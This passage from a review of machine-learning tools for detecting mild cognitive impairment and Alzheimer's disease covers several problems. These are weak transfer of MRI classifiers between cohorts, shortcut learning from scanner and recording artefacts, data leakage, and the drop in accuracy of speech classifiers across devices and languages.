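| All Alzheimer's patients | 0.962 | 0.600 | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| Milder patients | 0.944 | 0.619 | 59.4% | 65.8% |
| More advanced patients | 0.914 | 0.567 | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| Rotterdam participants with MCI | n/a | 0.611 | 62.8% | 61.5% |

The model trained on more advanced cases did not perform detectably better than chance. At the cut-off in the table, the best Graz model would flag about 240 of the 665 people, of whom about 29 would have MCI. This is a PPV of 12%, compared with an MCI prevalence of 7% in this population. The researchers chose each cut-off using the Rotterdam results, so a cut-off fixed beforehand would probably do worse.

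The most important result is in the last row, where a model trained in Rotterdam reached 0.611, no better than the models imported from Graz. If the imported models had struggled only because Rotterdam had a different scanner and different people, the model trained there should have done better. This suggests that these scans contain little information about who in the general population has MCI.

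The result of 0.61 may not be the upper limit. Each round of training had only about 43 people with MCI from which to learn weights for 170 measurements. The scan and the cognitive tests were a year apart on average, and many people classified as having MCI later lose that label. A classifier trained on a larger sample with more stable labels might do better, but it would need to improve a great deal to match the figures from Graz.

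Comparing Rotterdam with the four memory clinics is useful because the training patients were nearly the same. People with MCI had an average MMSE score of 26.9 in both settings, so the clinic patients were not obviously more impaired. However, the clinics took people whom doctors suspected of having a neurodegenerative disease, and de Vos's team excluded MCI with other causes. In Rotterdam, just over half of the MCI group had the nonamnestic form. These differences probably explain some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.60, although samples of this size could produce a gap that large by chance.

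A family doctor's patients fall somewhere between the clinic and Rotterdam groups. Patients sent for a scan after a complaint and a poor score on a paper test have already been selected, so the clinic figure may be the better guide for them. Scanning every older patient would be much closer to the Rotterdam study. The higher AUCs for Alzheimer's disease from Graz and ADNI apply to neither situation.

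### Scans from ordinary hospitals

The memory-clinic studies used scans that researchers had collected for a project. In *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*, Bottani and colleagues (2023) used scans that 39 hospitals in the Paris area had stored during routine care. They identified patients with dementia from diagnostic codes in the hospital records and compared the classifiers' performance with results on ADNI.

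Hospital scans differ in ways unrelated to the brain. Some patients receive an injection of contrast agent, which makes certain tissues show up brightly, and some scans are blurred. If doctors order contrast more often when they suspect a tumour than when they suspect dementia, and patients with dementia find it harder to lie still, a network could score well by marking blurred scans without contrast as dementia. This is called shortcut learning, also known as the Clever Hans effect after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

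Bottani's team varied the balance of contrast and image quality in the training data to measure how much these biases helped the classifiers. The biases raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by more than 17 percentage points, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The classifiers performed very poorly once the team removed both biases, and considerably worse than on ADNI even with the biases present.

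The Paris result concerns dementia, which usually changes the brain more than MCI does, so there is little reason to expect classifiers to perform better for MCI on the same kind of scan. Some of the failure may come from the labels, since hospital codes are a rough guide to a patient's condition.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) describes a method for detecting the disease from routine brain scans. The researchers trained the software on 17,076 of the hospital's scans from before 2019, using a procedure called MUCRAN that adjusts for confounding factors. Neuroscience News' *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease* reports an accuracy of 84.6% on newer scans from the same hospital, compared with 72.5% without MUCRAN. Accuracy was 90.3% at Brigham and Women's Hospital and 81.0% at other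 hospitals. These figures exclude patients for whom the software gave no answer because their scans differed too much from its training data.

Adjusting for confounders raised measured performance in Boston, but removing them lowered it in Paris. Both findings can be correct, because relying on a confounder inflates a classifier's results when the test scans have the same confounding as the training scans. If a hospital later changes its equipment or practices, that reliance causes errors, and a classifier without it does better. The Boston team tested on later scans, which may be why the adjustment helped.

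Poor image quality is a surprisingly small obstacle. *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center* (2020) started with 282 patients who had undergone routine scans. The researchers dropped six because of very poor image quality and one because the software failed. The reference standard was a less visible problem. Three neurologists agreed on each diagnosis using clinical, biological and imaging data. Because imaging helped determine the diagnosis, testing an MRI classifier against it tends to make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

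Shortcuts can also arise after the scan, when software prepares the image. Many pipelines first remove the skull and other tissue around the brain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) found that networks trained on ADNI relied mainly on brain volume rather than finer changes in the tissue. Volume is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, so such a network can still be useful, but it may offer little beyond the older method of measuring brain volume. The researchers recommend that developers routinely repeat their tests with different image preparation before clinical use.

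### Correcting for the scanner

Scanners differ in make, field strength and settings, and the same brain can give different measurements on two of them. Harmonisation tries to remove the difference after the fact. De Vos's team used ComBat, a common method which assumes that each site shifts a measurement by a fixed amount and also stretches or compresses its spread. For one measurement y from a person scanned at site i, the model is

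y = α + βx + γᵢ + δᵢε

Here α is the overall average and βx is the part that the person's characteristics, such as age and sex, predict. The site adds γᵢ and multiplies the person's remaining individual deviation, ε, by δᵢ. ComBat estimates these quantities and then computes the corrected value:

y* = (y − α − βx − γᵢ)/δᵢ + α + βx

Suppose the model predicts a hippocampal volume of 3.0 ml for a woman of a given age, and her scan measures 2.7 ml. Her scanner adds 0.2 ml and multiplies deviations from the prediction by 1.25. Subtracting the prediction and the 0.2 ml shift from her measurement leaves −0.5 ml. Dividing by 1.25 gives −0.4 ml, and adding that to the prediction gives a corrected volume of 2.6 ml.

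After ComBat, de Vos's team could see no remaining differences between the four Dutch clinics. They did not apply it between Graz and the clinics, where it might have helped the classifier most. Everyone in the Graz group was either healthy or had Alzheimer's disease, while the clinics had patients with complaints, MCI or Alzheimer's disease. If the average hippocampus differs between two such groups, ComBat cannot separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of disease, and it may remove some of both.

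The team included each patient's diagnosis and MMSE score among the characteristics in x, so that ComBat would preserve differences due to illness. But a clinic screening a patient doesn't have the diagnosis yet, so it would have to estimate the scanner's effect in advance, from earlier patients with known diagnoses or from healthy volunteers.

Bouts's team did something close to this. They repeatedly drew balanced samples of 68 unimpaired people from Graz and Rotterdam, attributed the differences between the two cities' groups to the scanners, and adjusted everyone else's measurements to correct for them. This assumes that unimpaired people in the two cities have similar brains. The AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62 were calculated after this correction, so most of the performance gap remained after harmonisation.

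### Training for unfamiliar scans

A developer can also try to make the classifier itself less sensitive to where a scan comes from. One way is to train on more varied data. Mazher, Parker and Alexander (2026), in *Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI*, present BrainFound, a foundation model, meaning a network that first learns general features from a large unlabelled collection and then adapts to a specific task. BrainFound started from a network trained on 142 million ordinary pictures, continued on about 10,000 unlabelled MRI scans, which it processed slice by slice, and finally learned from labelled scans. These are its AUCs for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition:

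| Tested on | Trained in the same cohort | Trained on NACC | Trained on ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACC | 0.883 | as left | 0.765 |
| ADNI | 0.810 | 0.830 | as left |
| OASIS | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.706 |
| AIBL | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.732 |

Performance depended heavily on the training cohort. On OASIS, the version trained on NACC scored 0.17 higher than the version trained on ADNI. It also outperformed the versions trained within ADNI, OASIS and AIBL, so a classifier does not necessarily perform worse on a cohort it wasn't trained on. NACC's varied recruitment is a plausible reason, but so is a larger supply of labelled scans.

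Overlap between data sets weakens the comparison. Mazher and colleagues acknowledge that the unlabelled scans included the data sets on which they later trained the classifier, although they excluded independent test sets. The table lists NACC and ADNI each as both a training set and a test set, so OASIS and AIBL are the cleaner tests. The team tested BrainFound for MCI only within ADNI, where its AUC was 0.766. The external results therefore add to the evidence on Alzheimer's disease but do not resolve the Rotterdam problem.

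Another approach, single-domain generalisation, uses one cohort and alters its scans during training so that the network meets more variety than the cohort contains. Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2025), in *Morphology-driven single-domain generalization for cross-cohort Alzheimer's disease detection using 3D MRIs*, trained on 4,647 people from NACC and tested on 3,126 from ADNI, AIBL and OASIS-3 without any retraining. Their method makes an altered copy of every training scan:

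1. If the person has Alzheimer's disease, the program shrinks bright structures slightly. It replaces each voxel (a small cube of the image) with roughly the lowest value in the surrounding block of 27 voxels.
2. If the person does not have Alzheimer's disease, it expands them, using roughly the highest value.
3. The network learns to give similar internal representations to scans with the same label, whether original or altered, and different representations to scans with different labels.
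4. It learns at the same time to classify the original scans.

The minimum is approximate because a network cannot easily learn through a strict minimum, which depends on only one of the 27 values. The researchers use a smooth version, −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βs), where s runs over the 27 values, each minus an adjustable weight. The larger β is, the closer the result comes to the true minimum. Training adjusts both β and the weights.

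The method's average F1 score on the three outside cohorts was 5.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV as 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV). Because PPV changes with the share of test subjects who are ill, F1 does too. The researchers chose their main setting using only NACC data, which is good practice because tuning on the outside cohorts would have made them part of the training.

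A five-point gain is useful for Alzheimer's disease, but it is less clear how this method would help with MCI. The altered copies make Alzheimer's brains look more shrunken and the other brains fuller, so they add examples at the two ends of the range, while most people with MCI fall in the middle.

### The same person in training and test sets

All these comparisons start from the result within the home cohort, which may itself be too high because of data leakage. ADNI participants return for repeat scans over several years. If a developer splits the scans at random, one person's 2015 scan can land in the training set and their 2016 scan in the test set. The two images will be very similar and will usually carry the same label, so the network can classify the second one correctly from features specific to that person, without having learned anything about Alzheimer's disease.

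Testing a classifier on people whose scans were also used to train it can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose it classifies 60% of new people correctly, but 30% of the test scans come from people in the training set, and it gets all of those right by matching them to the same people's training scans. Its measured accuracy will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. The extra 12 points will not carry over to a clinic, where all the patients are new.

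The remedy is to split by person before doing anything else. *BrainDINO* (2026), which presents another foundation model for brain MRI, does this for ADNI: all of a participant's scans go into either the training set or the test set, and the result is an average over five such splits. To check somebody else's work, a reviewer can do the following:

- Ask for the participant numbers in each set and look for any that appear in both. Counting scans is not enough.
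- Find out when the split took place. If the developer first cut each scan into slices or made altered copies, pieces of one image may be on both sides.
- Run the classifier again with a split by person. A large drop points to leakage.
- Search for near-identical images across the sets, especially when the data come from several collections, since one volunteer may have joined two studies.
- Check whether the developer used the test set to choose measurements, settings or the cut-off.

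Accuracy can be modest when no person's scans appear in both the training and test sets. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) kept the sets separate in this way and tested a classifier on 63 scans, split equally among normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's disease. Using the images alone, the classifier put 58.7% of scans in the right group, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With so few scans, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Adding measured brain volumes raised accuracy to 73.0%. Most of the remaining errors were between MCI and normal cognition, because the brain volumes of these two groups overlapped heavily.

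Accuracy rose to 87.3% when the researchers added cognitive test scores. They warn against taking this as evidence that the classifier interprets the images better. ADNI's entry rules for MCI rely on such scores, so including them gives the classifier part of the information used to assign the label. Splitting the data by person does not catch this problem, so a reviewer has to compare the inputs with the rules that produced the labels.

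## Do speech classifiers respond to the illness or to the recording?

Speech classifiers can learn to recognize the recording conditions instead of the illness, and splitting the data by person does not fix this. If researchers record most of their patients in one room and most of their healthy volunteers in another, a classifier can identify a speaker's group from the background hum alone. This is called shortcut learning, and it also affected the classifiers trained on Paris hospital scans. The best-documented example in speech research comes from the Pitt corpus, the most widely used collection of English recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

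### Three experiments on the Pitt corpus

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a gap in published results. Teams that used the original Pitt recordings had reported accuracies as high as 94.2%, while teams that used only the audio from ADReSS or its 2021 successor, ADReSSo, had stayed below 80%. ADReSS and ADReSSo contain Pitt recordings with the noise reduced.

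Liu's team trained wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. For comparison, they used ADReSS, ADReSSo and a set of Mandarin recordings from Shanghai, in which 120 patients and 173 healthy people described the same picture.

1. They trained and tested on the first 35 seconds of each recording. Accuracy was 97.2% on the original Pitt recordings and between 77.7% and 81.0% on the other three sets.
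2. They trained on the participants' speech alone, then had the model guess each participant's diagnosis from the interviewer's voice. It was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin set.
3. They kept only the silent stretches, joined them together and used the first 35 seconds of the result. Accuracy was 98.9% on Pitt, 61.3% on ADReSSo, 57.3% on the Mandarin set and 56.7% on ADReSS.

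An interviewer's voice should contain no sign of the patient's illness, but both people are recorded in the same room with the same microphone. The Mandarin result is close to what a model would achieve by labelling every speaker healthy, since 59% of them were. The paper does not say whether the interviewer clips came from sessions the model had trained on. If they did, the model may have recognised individual sessions by their background, which would inflate the 83.1%, but the model would still be responding to the recording.

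The silence experiment is more conclusive. Long pauses are a real sign of impairment, but joining the silences into one piece makes it hard for a network to measure the length of each pause. The experiment also rules out the sound of an older voice as a shortcut. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, balanced ADReSS by age and sex, but in the full Pitt corpus 38% of the Alzheimer's recordings come from people aged 75 or over, compared with 8% of the healthy ones.

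Liu's team then cleaned the recordings with software that estimated the level of steady background noise in each frequency band, muted anything quieter, and set every recording to the same peak volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the Pitt silences and from 97.2% to 82.0% on the full Pitt recordings. It barely changed on the full Mandarin recordings (81.0% to 80.7%), so the cleaning probably removed little useful information about speech.

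Cleaning did not completely remove the problem. With 260 silent clips, about half from patients, 63.1% accuracy is still clearly better than chance. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) also examines ADReSSo and points out that researchers often record patients and controls in different acoustic settings. This difference affects acoustic features much more than transcript features.

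*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that a test on held-back recordings from the same collection cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on the background, because those recordings have the same accidental link between background and diagnosis. It can also be hard to tell which published results are suspect. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that DementiaBank distributes both the original Pitt recordings and a denoised version, and that papers often do not say which they used.

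### Five other collections

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same fault in five other clinical speech collections. None of the five concerns dementia. They compared classifiers that received the first second of each recording, its silent stretches or the whole recording. These are their results with wav2vec 2.0, as F1 scores averaged across the groups and weighted by group size:

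| Collection | What the classifier had to identify | Speakers | First second | Silence | Full recording | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
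| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

In three of the five datasets, the classifier did at least as well on silence as on the full recording. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier identify where each recording was made. It scored 0.89 on silence, which shows that a recording site can leave a recognisable trace. The score fell to 0.66 after denoising, which suggests that much of the trace was background noise.

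The evidence of a faulty diagnosis is much weaker for these datasets than for Pitt. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers, or three people in TORGO and seven in MDVR-KCL. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of participants were not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. A score of 0.74, with or without speech, is only a little better. Jouaiti and Ma also say their results do not show that such artefacts account for all of the classifiers' performance, and they do not identify where the artefacts come from.

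### Checks a developer can run

Developers can adapt most of these experiments to their own data. Each could produce a result that should worry them, but would still leave a question unresolved.

| Check | Warning sign | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Classify from silence alone | Accuracy well above chance | Whether the full tool relies on the same cue. A chance result does not rule out artefacts that only affect speech, such as echo. |
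| Classify from the interviewer alone | Accuracy well above chance | Whether the cue is the room or the way the interviewer treated the patient |
| Classify from the first second | Almost the same accuracy as with the full recording | Whether the cue is an artefact, if the patient is already speaking |
| Denoise, then retrain | A large drop | Whether the software removed noise or useful detail in the voice |
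| Hold out a whole site or device | A large drop on the held-out recordings | Whether the cause is the recording, the patients or the labels |
| Record the same people on several microphones at once | A person's score changes with the microphone | Whether the score reflects illness on any microphone |

How to interpret the first-second check depends on how the recordings begin. In DAIC-WOZ, 84% of recordings had no detected speech in the first second, so a good score there suggests the classifier is using something other than speech. In Neurovoz, the figure was only 10%, so the classifier usually had some of the patient's voice to use.

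A classifier that succeeds using only the interviewer's speech may be relying on the interviewer's words rather than the sound of the room. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on transcripts from three collections of depression interviews. In an Italian collection, one network had an average F1 of 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. In the two English collections, a second network focused on a few questions, such as whether the person still went to therapy, and the interviewer's follow-up depended on the answer. However, on held-back interviews from DAIC-WOZ, one of the English collections, the first network scored lower from the interviewers' words (0.53) than from the participants' (0.68).

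Something similar may have happened in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, 2026), which used transcripts of ADReSSo recordings. The words that pointed most strongly to Alzheimer's disease included "going", "okay", "happening", "tell" and "picture". Samanta interprets them as signs of vague and hesitant speech. But an interviewer might also use them to prompt a participant who has stopped describing the picture, and Samanta transcribed the recordings without separating the speakers. Repeating the analysis on the participants' words alone would help settle the question.

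Denoising is more useful for detecting a classifier's reliance on recording conditions than for correcting it. Sun and colleagues trained the same kinds of models on the original Pitt recordings and on cleaned versions, then tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate collection of 56 picture descriptions. Models trained on cleaned speech often did better on Pitt, but the best result on Lu, an F1 of 0.745, came from a model trained on the original recordings. Applying the same noise reduction to both collections narrowed the gap but did not close it.

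This is surprising, since the original Pitt recordings contain the shortcut. One possible reason is that Sun's main model was only a small classifier trained on top of a fixed speech network. It did slightly worse on the original recordings than on the denoised ones, so it may have made little use of the background. Liu's team adjusted the speech network itself, which could have made the shortcut easier to learn. Lu is also small, so a score like 0.745 has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

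To test a classifier on a site left out of its training, a developer needs recordings of both patients and healthy people from every site. If one site recorded only patients, the classifier can learn to recognise the site instead of the illness, and a test on that site will include no healthy people. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) provides software for finding such problems before anyone trains a classifier for clinical use.

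Tran, Restar and Kindo (2026) report in *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* that variation in sound level was the most influential feature in their acoustic classifier for normal cognition, MCI and dementia. They treat this variation as a possible sign of impairment, but it also depends on background noise and the speaker's distance from the microphone. Testing the classifier on silence alone would help to separate these explanations, but they report no such test. Setting recordings to the same volume is not enough to rule out an effect of recording conditions. Jouaiti and Ma did this for TORGO, where loudness had also been the main cue, and still obtained an F1 of 0.92 from silence.

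### From picture descriptions to consultations

WATCH-SS is a tool for detecting cognitive impairment from what patients say during ordinary visits to the doctor. Pugh, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *WATCH-SS*, trained it on the ADReSS picture descriptions and then tried it on real consultations. It works in three stages:

1. Detectors search the sound and transcript for fillers such as "um", repeated words, wrong words, vague words and pauses.
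2. The program turns these into summary figures, such as fillers per word spoken, the average number of words between fillers and the total length of the silences relative to speaking time.
3. A classifier combines the figures into a prediction.

The classifier's AUC was 0.80 (95% CI 0.68 to 0.90) on the 48 speakers in the ADReSS test set and 0.63 (95% CI 0.43 to 0.83) on 24 clinic visits.

Twelve of the 24 patients were impaired and 12 were not, which gives 144 pairs of one impaired and one unimpaired patient. An AUC of 0.63 means that the impaired patient scored higher in 91 of those pairs. The interval includes both 0.5 (guessing) and 0.80 (the ADReSS result), so the test cannot show that the tool does better than guessing in consultations, or that it does worse there than on ADReSS. It does make an AUC of 0.9 unlikely. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side of the estimate would take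 roughly 240 patients in each group.

The cut-off carried over even less well than the ranking of patients did, and the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.32. If this is the F1 for the impaired group, as is usual, the only counts that fit are three of the 12 impaired patients flagged and four of the 12 unimpaired ones. In that case, the tool's sensitivity was 25%, with an interval from about 9% to 53%.

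The sample was also easier to classify in some ways than a family doctor's patients. Pugh's team found the impaired patients by searching medical records for terms such as "dementia" and "cognitive impairment", so a doctor had already noticed the problem. They excluded two whose impairment did not seem to be due to Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. The patients counted as unimpaired had none of these terms in their records. Since doctors record so few cases of MCI, some of them may have been impaired, which would make the tool look worse than it was.

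Pugh's team attribute the poor result to the way patients speak in consultations, where their turns are shorter and more fragmented than in a picture description. This is plausible because the tool measures the distance between two fillers only within a single utterance, so an answer with only one filler, such as "um, since Tuesday", contains no distance to measure. They plan to have doctors ask an open question, such as what a typical day looks like, to get a longer sample.

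They have not yet tested this explanation, and other things changed along with the length of the turns. The clinic patients were about 75 on average, compared with 66 in ADReSS. The pause detector used a fixed loudness threshold tuned on ADReSS, so a different microphone or volume setting could change what counted as a pause. The doctor may also have been typing during some of the silences. Cutting the ADReSS descriptions into fragments as short as the consultation turns, then measuring how far the AUC falls, could isolate the effect of short turns. Consultation speech is still of some use, because the New York tool, which was trained on consultations, had an AUC of about 0.73.

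### Microphones and telephone lines

Researchers disagree about how much the recording device matters. Grillo, Brosious and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Smartphones and Software on Acoustic Voice Measures*, found no significant differences when they recorded the same people on smartphones and a head-mounted microphone. *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* reports that different smartphones, tablets and recording methods can produce significantly different measures of voice quality. The researchers tested only one unit of each device, so some of the differences may come from the individual units rather than the models.

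These findings matter more for screening than for tracking. Grillo and colleagues had in mind daily recordings of one person's voice, where a constant error from the phone largely cancels out when the recordings are compared. A screening tool compares a single recording with a fixed cut-off, so the same error can change the result.

*Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* found, in 28 interviews, that smartphone recordings showed more shimmer (variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next) than those from a dedicated recorder. People with dementia also tend to have more shimmer, so a phone could make a healthy person sound more impaired. Some interviews had crackling or lost sound, and three participants' phone interviews contained no usable examples of the vowel the researchers wanted to measure.

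A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes part of the voice. A tool trained on full-range recordings may rely on sound outside that range, so its results in a clinic do not show that it will work over the phone.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a recording device is to record the same speech on two devices at once, since neither the speaker nor the words change. *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones* did this with an iPhone beside a studio microphone. The 45 volunteers were healthy men aged 22 to 50 in a soundproof room, so a developer would need to repeat the test with older patients in a consulting room. The test should also cover a wide range of devices, as in *Smartphone automated motor and speech analysis for early detection*, which compares recordings from 20 smartphones with high-quality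 audio.

### Room noise and other voices

*Impact of Environmental Noise on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2022) notes that research recordings typically come from quiet rooms. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) added controlled amounts of noise and echo to ADReSSo recordings and counted how often a classifier's answer changed. The noise ranged from mild to as loud as the speech.

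Noise had a much larger effect than echo. In the most extreme comparison, which used the first layer of a speech network, artificial noise changed 51% of predictions and artificial echo changed 8%. The researchers also directly shifted the network's internal values in the direction that heavy noise shifts them. This changed up to 42% of their best classifier's predictions. Most of the changes were from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy", which in a clinic would mean missed patients.

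The original recordings of patients and healthy people did not differ significantly in background noise. A developer who finds no difference in noise levels between the groups therefore cannot assume that the tool will work in a noisy clinic. The experiment does not prove that the classifier had learned a shortcut, because a classifier that relied only on real signs of illness could also fail if noise hid them.

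A second speaker is a harder problem because the interfering sound is also speech. If software assigns some of the doctor's words to the patient, the doctor's voice affects the patient's score. In *Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Conversations With Humanoid Robots*, participants and the psychologist wore throat microphones, which pick up little sound from the room, alongside ordinary ones. This made it easier to tell when each person was speaking, but few patients would want to wear a throat microphone to a routine appointment.

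### Transcription errors

Tools that analyse words are more vulnerable to transcription errors than to background hum. The usual measure of these errors is the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and N is the number of words the person said.

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) measured transcription errors in voice commands to a digital assistant. The error rate averaged about 12% for unimpaired people and 14% for people with MCI, with no detectable difference, but it was higher for people with dementia. The researchers expect a wider gap in spontaneous speech. If errors increase with impairment, they could accidentally help a classifier detect it, but the pattern might change when the transcription software is updated.

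*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper sometimes produces text when nobody is speaking, so a patient's long pause could add words to the transcript that they never said. Removing repeated loops and phrases that Whisper often produces by mistake reduced these errors, and the best results came from also using software to detect speech.

Samanta tested how much the choice of transcription software affects a diagnosis by running two sizes of Whisper on the same 166 ADReSSo recordings. The larger version raised the balanced accuracy of one classifier from 73.5% to 78.5% and of another from 74.9% to 77.6%. Samanta reports both gains as statistically significant, but the significance test treats 25 overlapping splits of the same people as independent, which overstates the certainty. Samanta also did not count the transcription errors,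 so it is unclear how many the larger version avoided. Even so, gains of three to five points are large enough that a developer who changes the transcription software should validate the whole tool again.

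## Do speech classifiers work in languages they were not trained on?

Speech classifiers are usually less accurate in languages they were not trained on. Measures of timing seem to lose less accuracy than measures of vocabulary, but most of the evidence concerns Alzheimer's dementia, which is easier to detect than MCI. Researchers who test a tool in a new language nearly always use a new clinic, new microphones and new patients as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the language.

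### Pauses, pronouns and pitch

People who struggle to find a word tend to pause, whatever language they speak. Software can measure a pause without recognising any words, so pauses are good candidates for a tool that works across languages. But the typical number of syllables spoken per second varies between languages, so a developer who uses speaking rate has to compare each speaker's rate with the norm for their own language.

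Measures based on words depend on grammar. English speakers with Alzheimer's disease tend to use more pronouns and fewer nouns, so a high pronoun-to-noun ratio counts as a warning sign. Healthy Spanish speakers leave out many subject pronouns because the verb ending already shows who is acting, so the same ratio means something different in Spanish. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) notes that patients who speak Bengali, which has a more complex pronoun system, use too few pronouns, which a classifier trained on English would score as a sign of health.

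Word frequency has a similar problem. Impaired speakers tend to use common words, so rare words suggest good health. In a language with many word endings, one noun has many forms, and each form is rarer than the English equivalent. A tool that counts each form separately could therefore overrate an impaired speaker's vocabulary.

The role of pitch also differs between languages. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch helps determine which word it is. Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Multidimensional Prosodic and Semantic Coherence Modeling for Mandarin Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* that developers therefore cannot simply carry speech markers over from English.

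In *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026) compared acoustic measures in five speech collections, two in English and one each in Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese. Average pause length ranked among the 20 most useful measures in four of the five collections. Speaking rate ranked among the top 20 in three, and it was most informative when people described a picture or read aloud. In Mandarin and Japanese, where pitch can distinguish words, the classifiers relied more on the voice's position within the octave than on how much its pitch rose and fell.

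The team trained a separate classifier for each collection and never tested one on another, so these rankings do not show that a tool would transfer. The task also changed with the language, as the Spanish speakers read the opening of *Don Quixote* aloud while the Japanese speakers chatted with a psychiatrist.

Translating a task can make it easier or harder. A short, common word on a memory list may become a long or rare one. People will name fewer animals in a minute if the names are longer. Pictures can also be more familiar in one country than another. Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues organised the TAUKADIAL challenge, in which Chinese speakers saw three scenes from Taiwanese culture and English speakers saw three other pictures, including the Cookie Theft, which shows an American kitchen (*Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English*, 2024). Using different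 pictures avoids showing people in Taiwan an unfamiliar scene, but the two groups no longer do the same task. Developers need results from healthy speakers of each language to find out whether the versions are equally hard.

### From English to Spanish

Pérez-Toro's team trained classifiers on English speakers and tested them on Spanish speakers without any adjustment. The English recordings came from the Pitt corpus and the Spanish ones from a memory clinic in Chile. All participants were native speakers and described the Cookie Theft picture. The team started with 440 people, dropped 56 because of faulty recordings or missing information, and removed another 173 to make the groups similar in age, sex and education.

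| | English, Alzheimer's | English, healthy | Spanish, Alzheimer's | Spanish, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 59 | 47 | 47 |
| Average age | 65.2 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 64.3 |
| Average years of education | 13.8 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 14.5 |
| Average MMSE score | 20.0 | not given | 22.1 | not given |

The timing measures included the length of pauses and words. The word-based measures covered the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, how specific each word was ("bulldog" is more specific than "animal"), and how far apart neighbouring words were in meaning. These are the AUCs:

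| Measures | Tested on English speakers | Tested on Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The combined classifier looked best in English but did significantly worse in Spanish than the one that used timing alone. The English test included only a fifth of the English speakers, about 23 people, so the differences between the three classifiers in that test could easily be due to chance. The Spanish test included all 94 Spanish speakers.

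The evidence for timing is weaker than it looks in the table. The team reported the classifier settings that gave the best AUCs across both tests, so the choice of settings depended partly on the Spanish results. When they repeated the Spanish test with a support vector machine, timing had an AUC of 0.458 at most, slightly worse than guessing, while words had 0.603. If slow, halting speech were a robust sign of Alzheimer's disease in both languages, a standard classifier should have been able to use it.

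Age may also have helped the timing classifier, because older people tend to speak more slowly and the Spanish-speaking patients were on average six years older than their comparison group. The age difference was not statistically significant.

Even without these doubts, the study would not show that timing detects MCI in Spanish, because its patients had established dementia. Their average MMSE scores were several points below those of the MCI patients in the Dutch memory clinics and Rotterdam.

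A drug trial provides some evidence from milder cases. In *Generalizability of digital speech and language assessments in MCI/mild AD*, De Lillo, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed picture descriptions from 244 people with MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease. Of these, 84 spoke Danish, 61 Spanish, 59 German and 40 Dutch. The study measured five features: the number of objects described, the number of nouns, speaking rate, pronoun-to-noun ratio and average word length.

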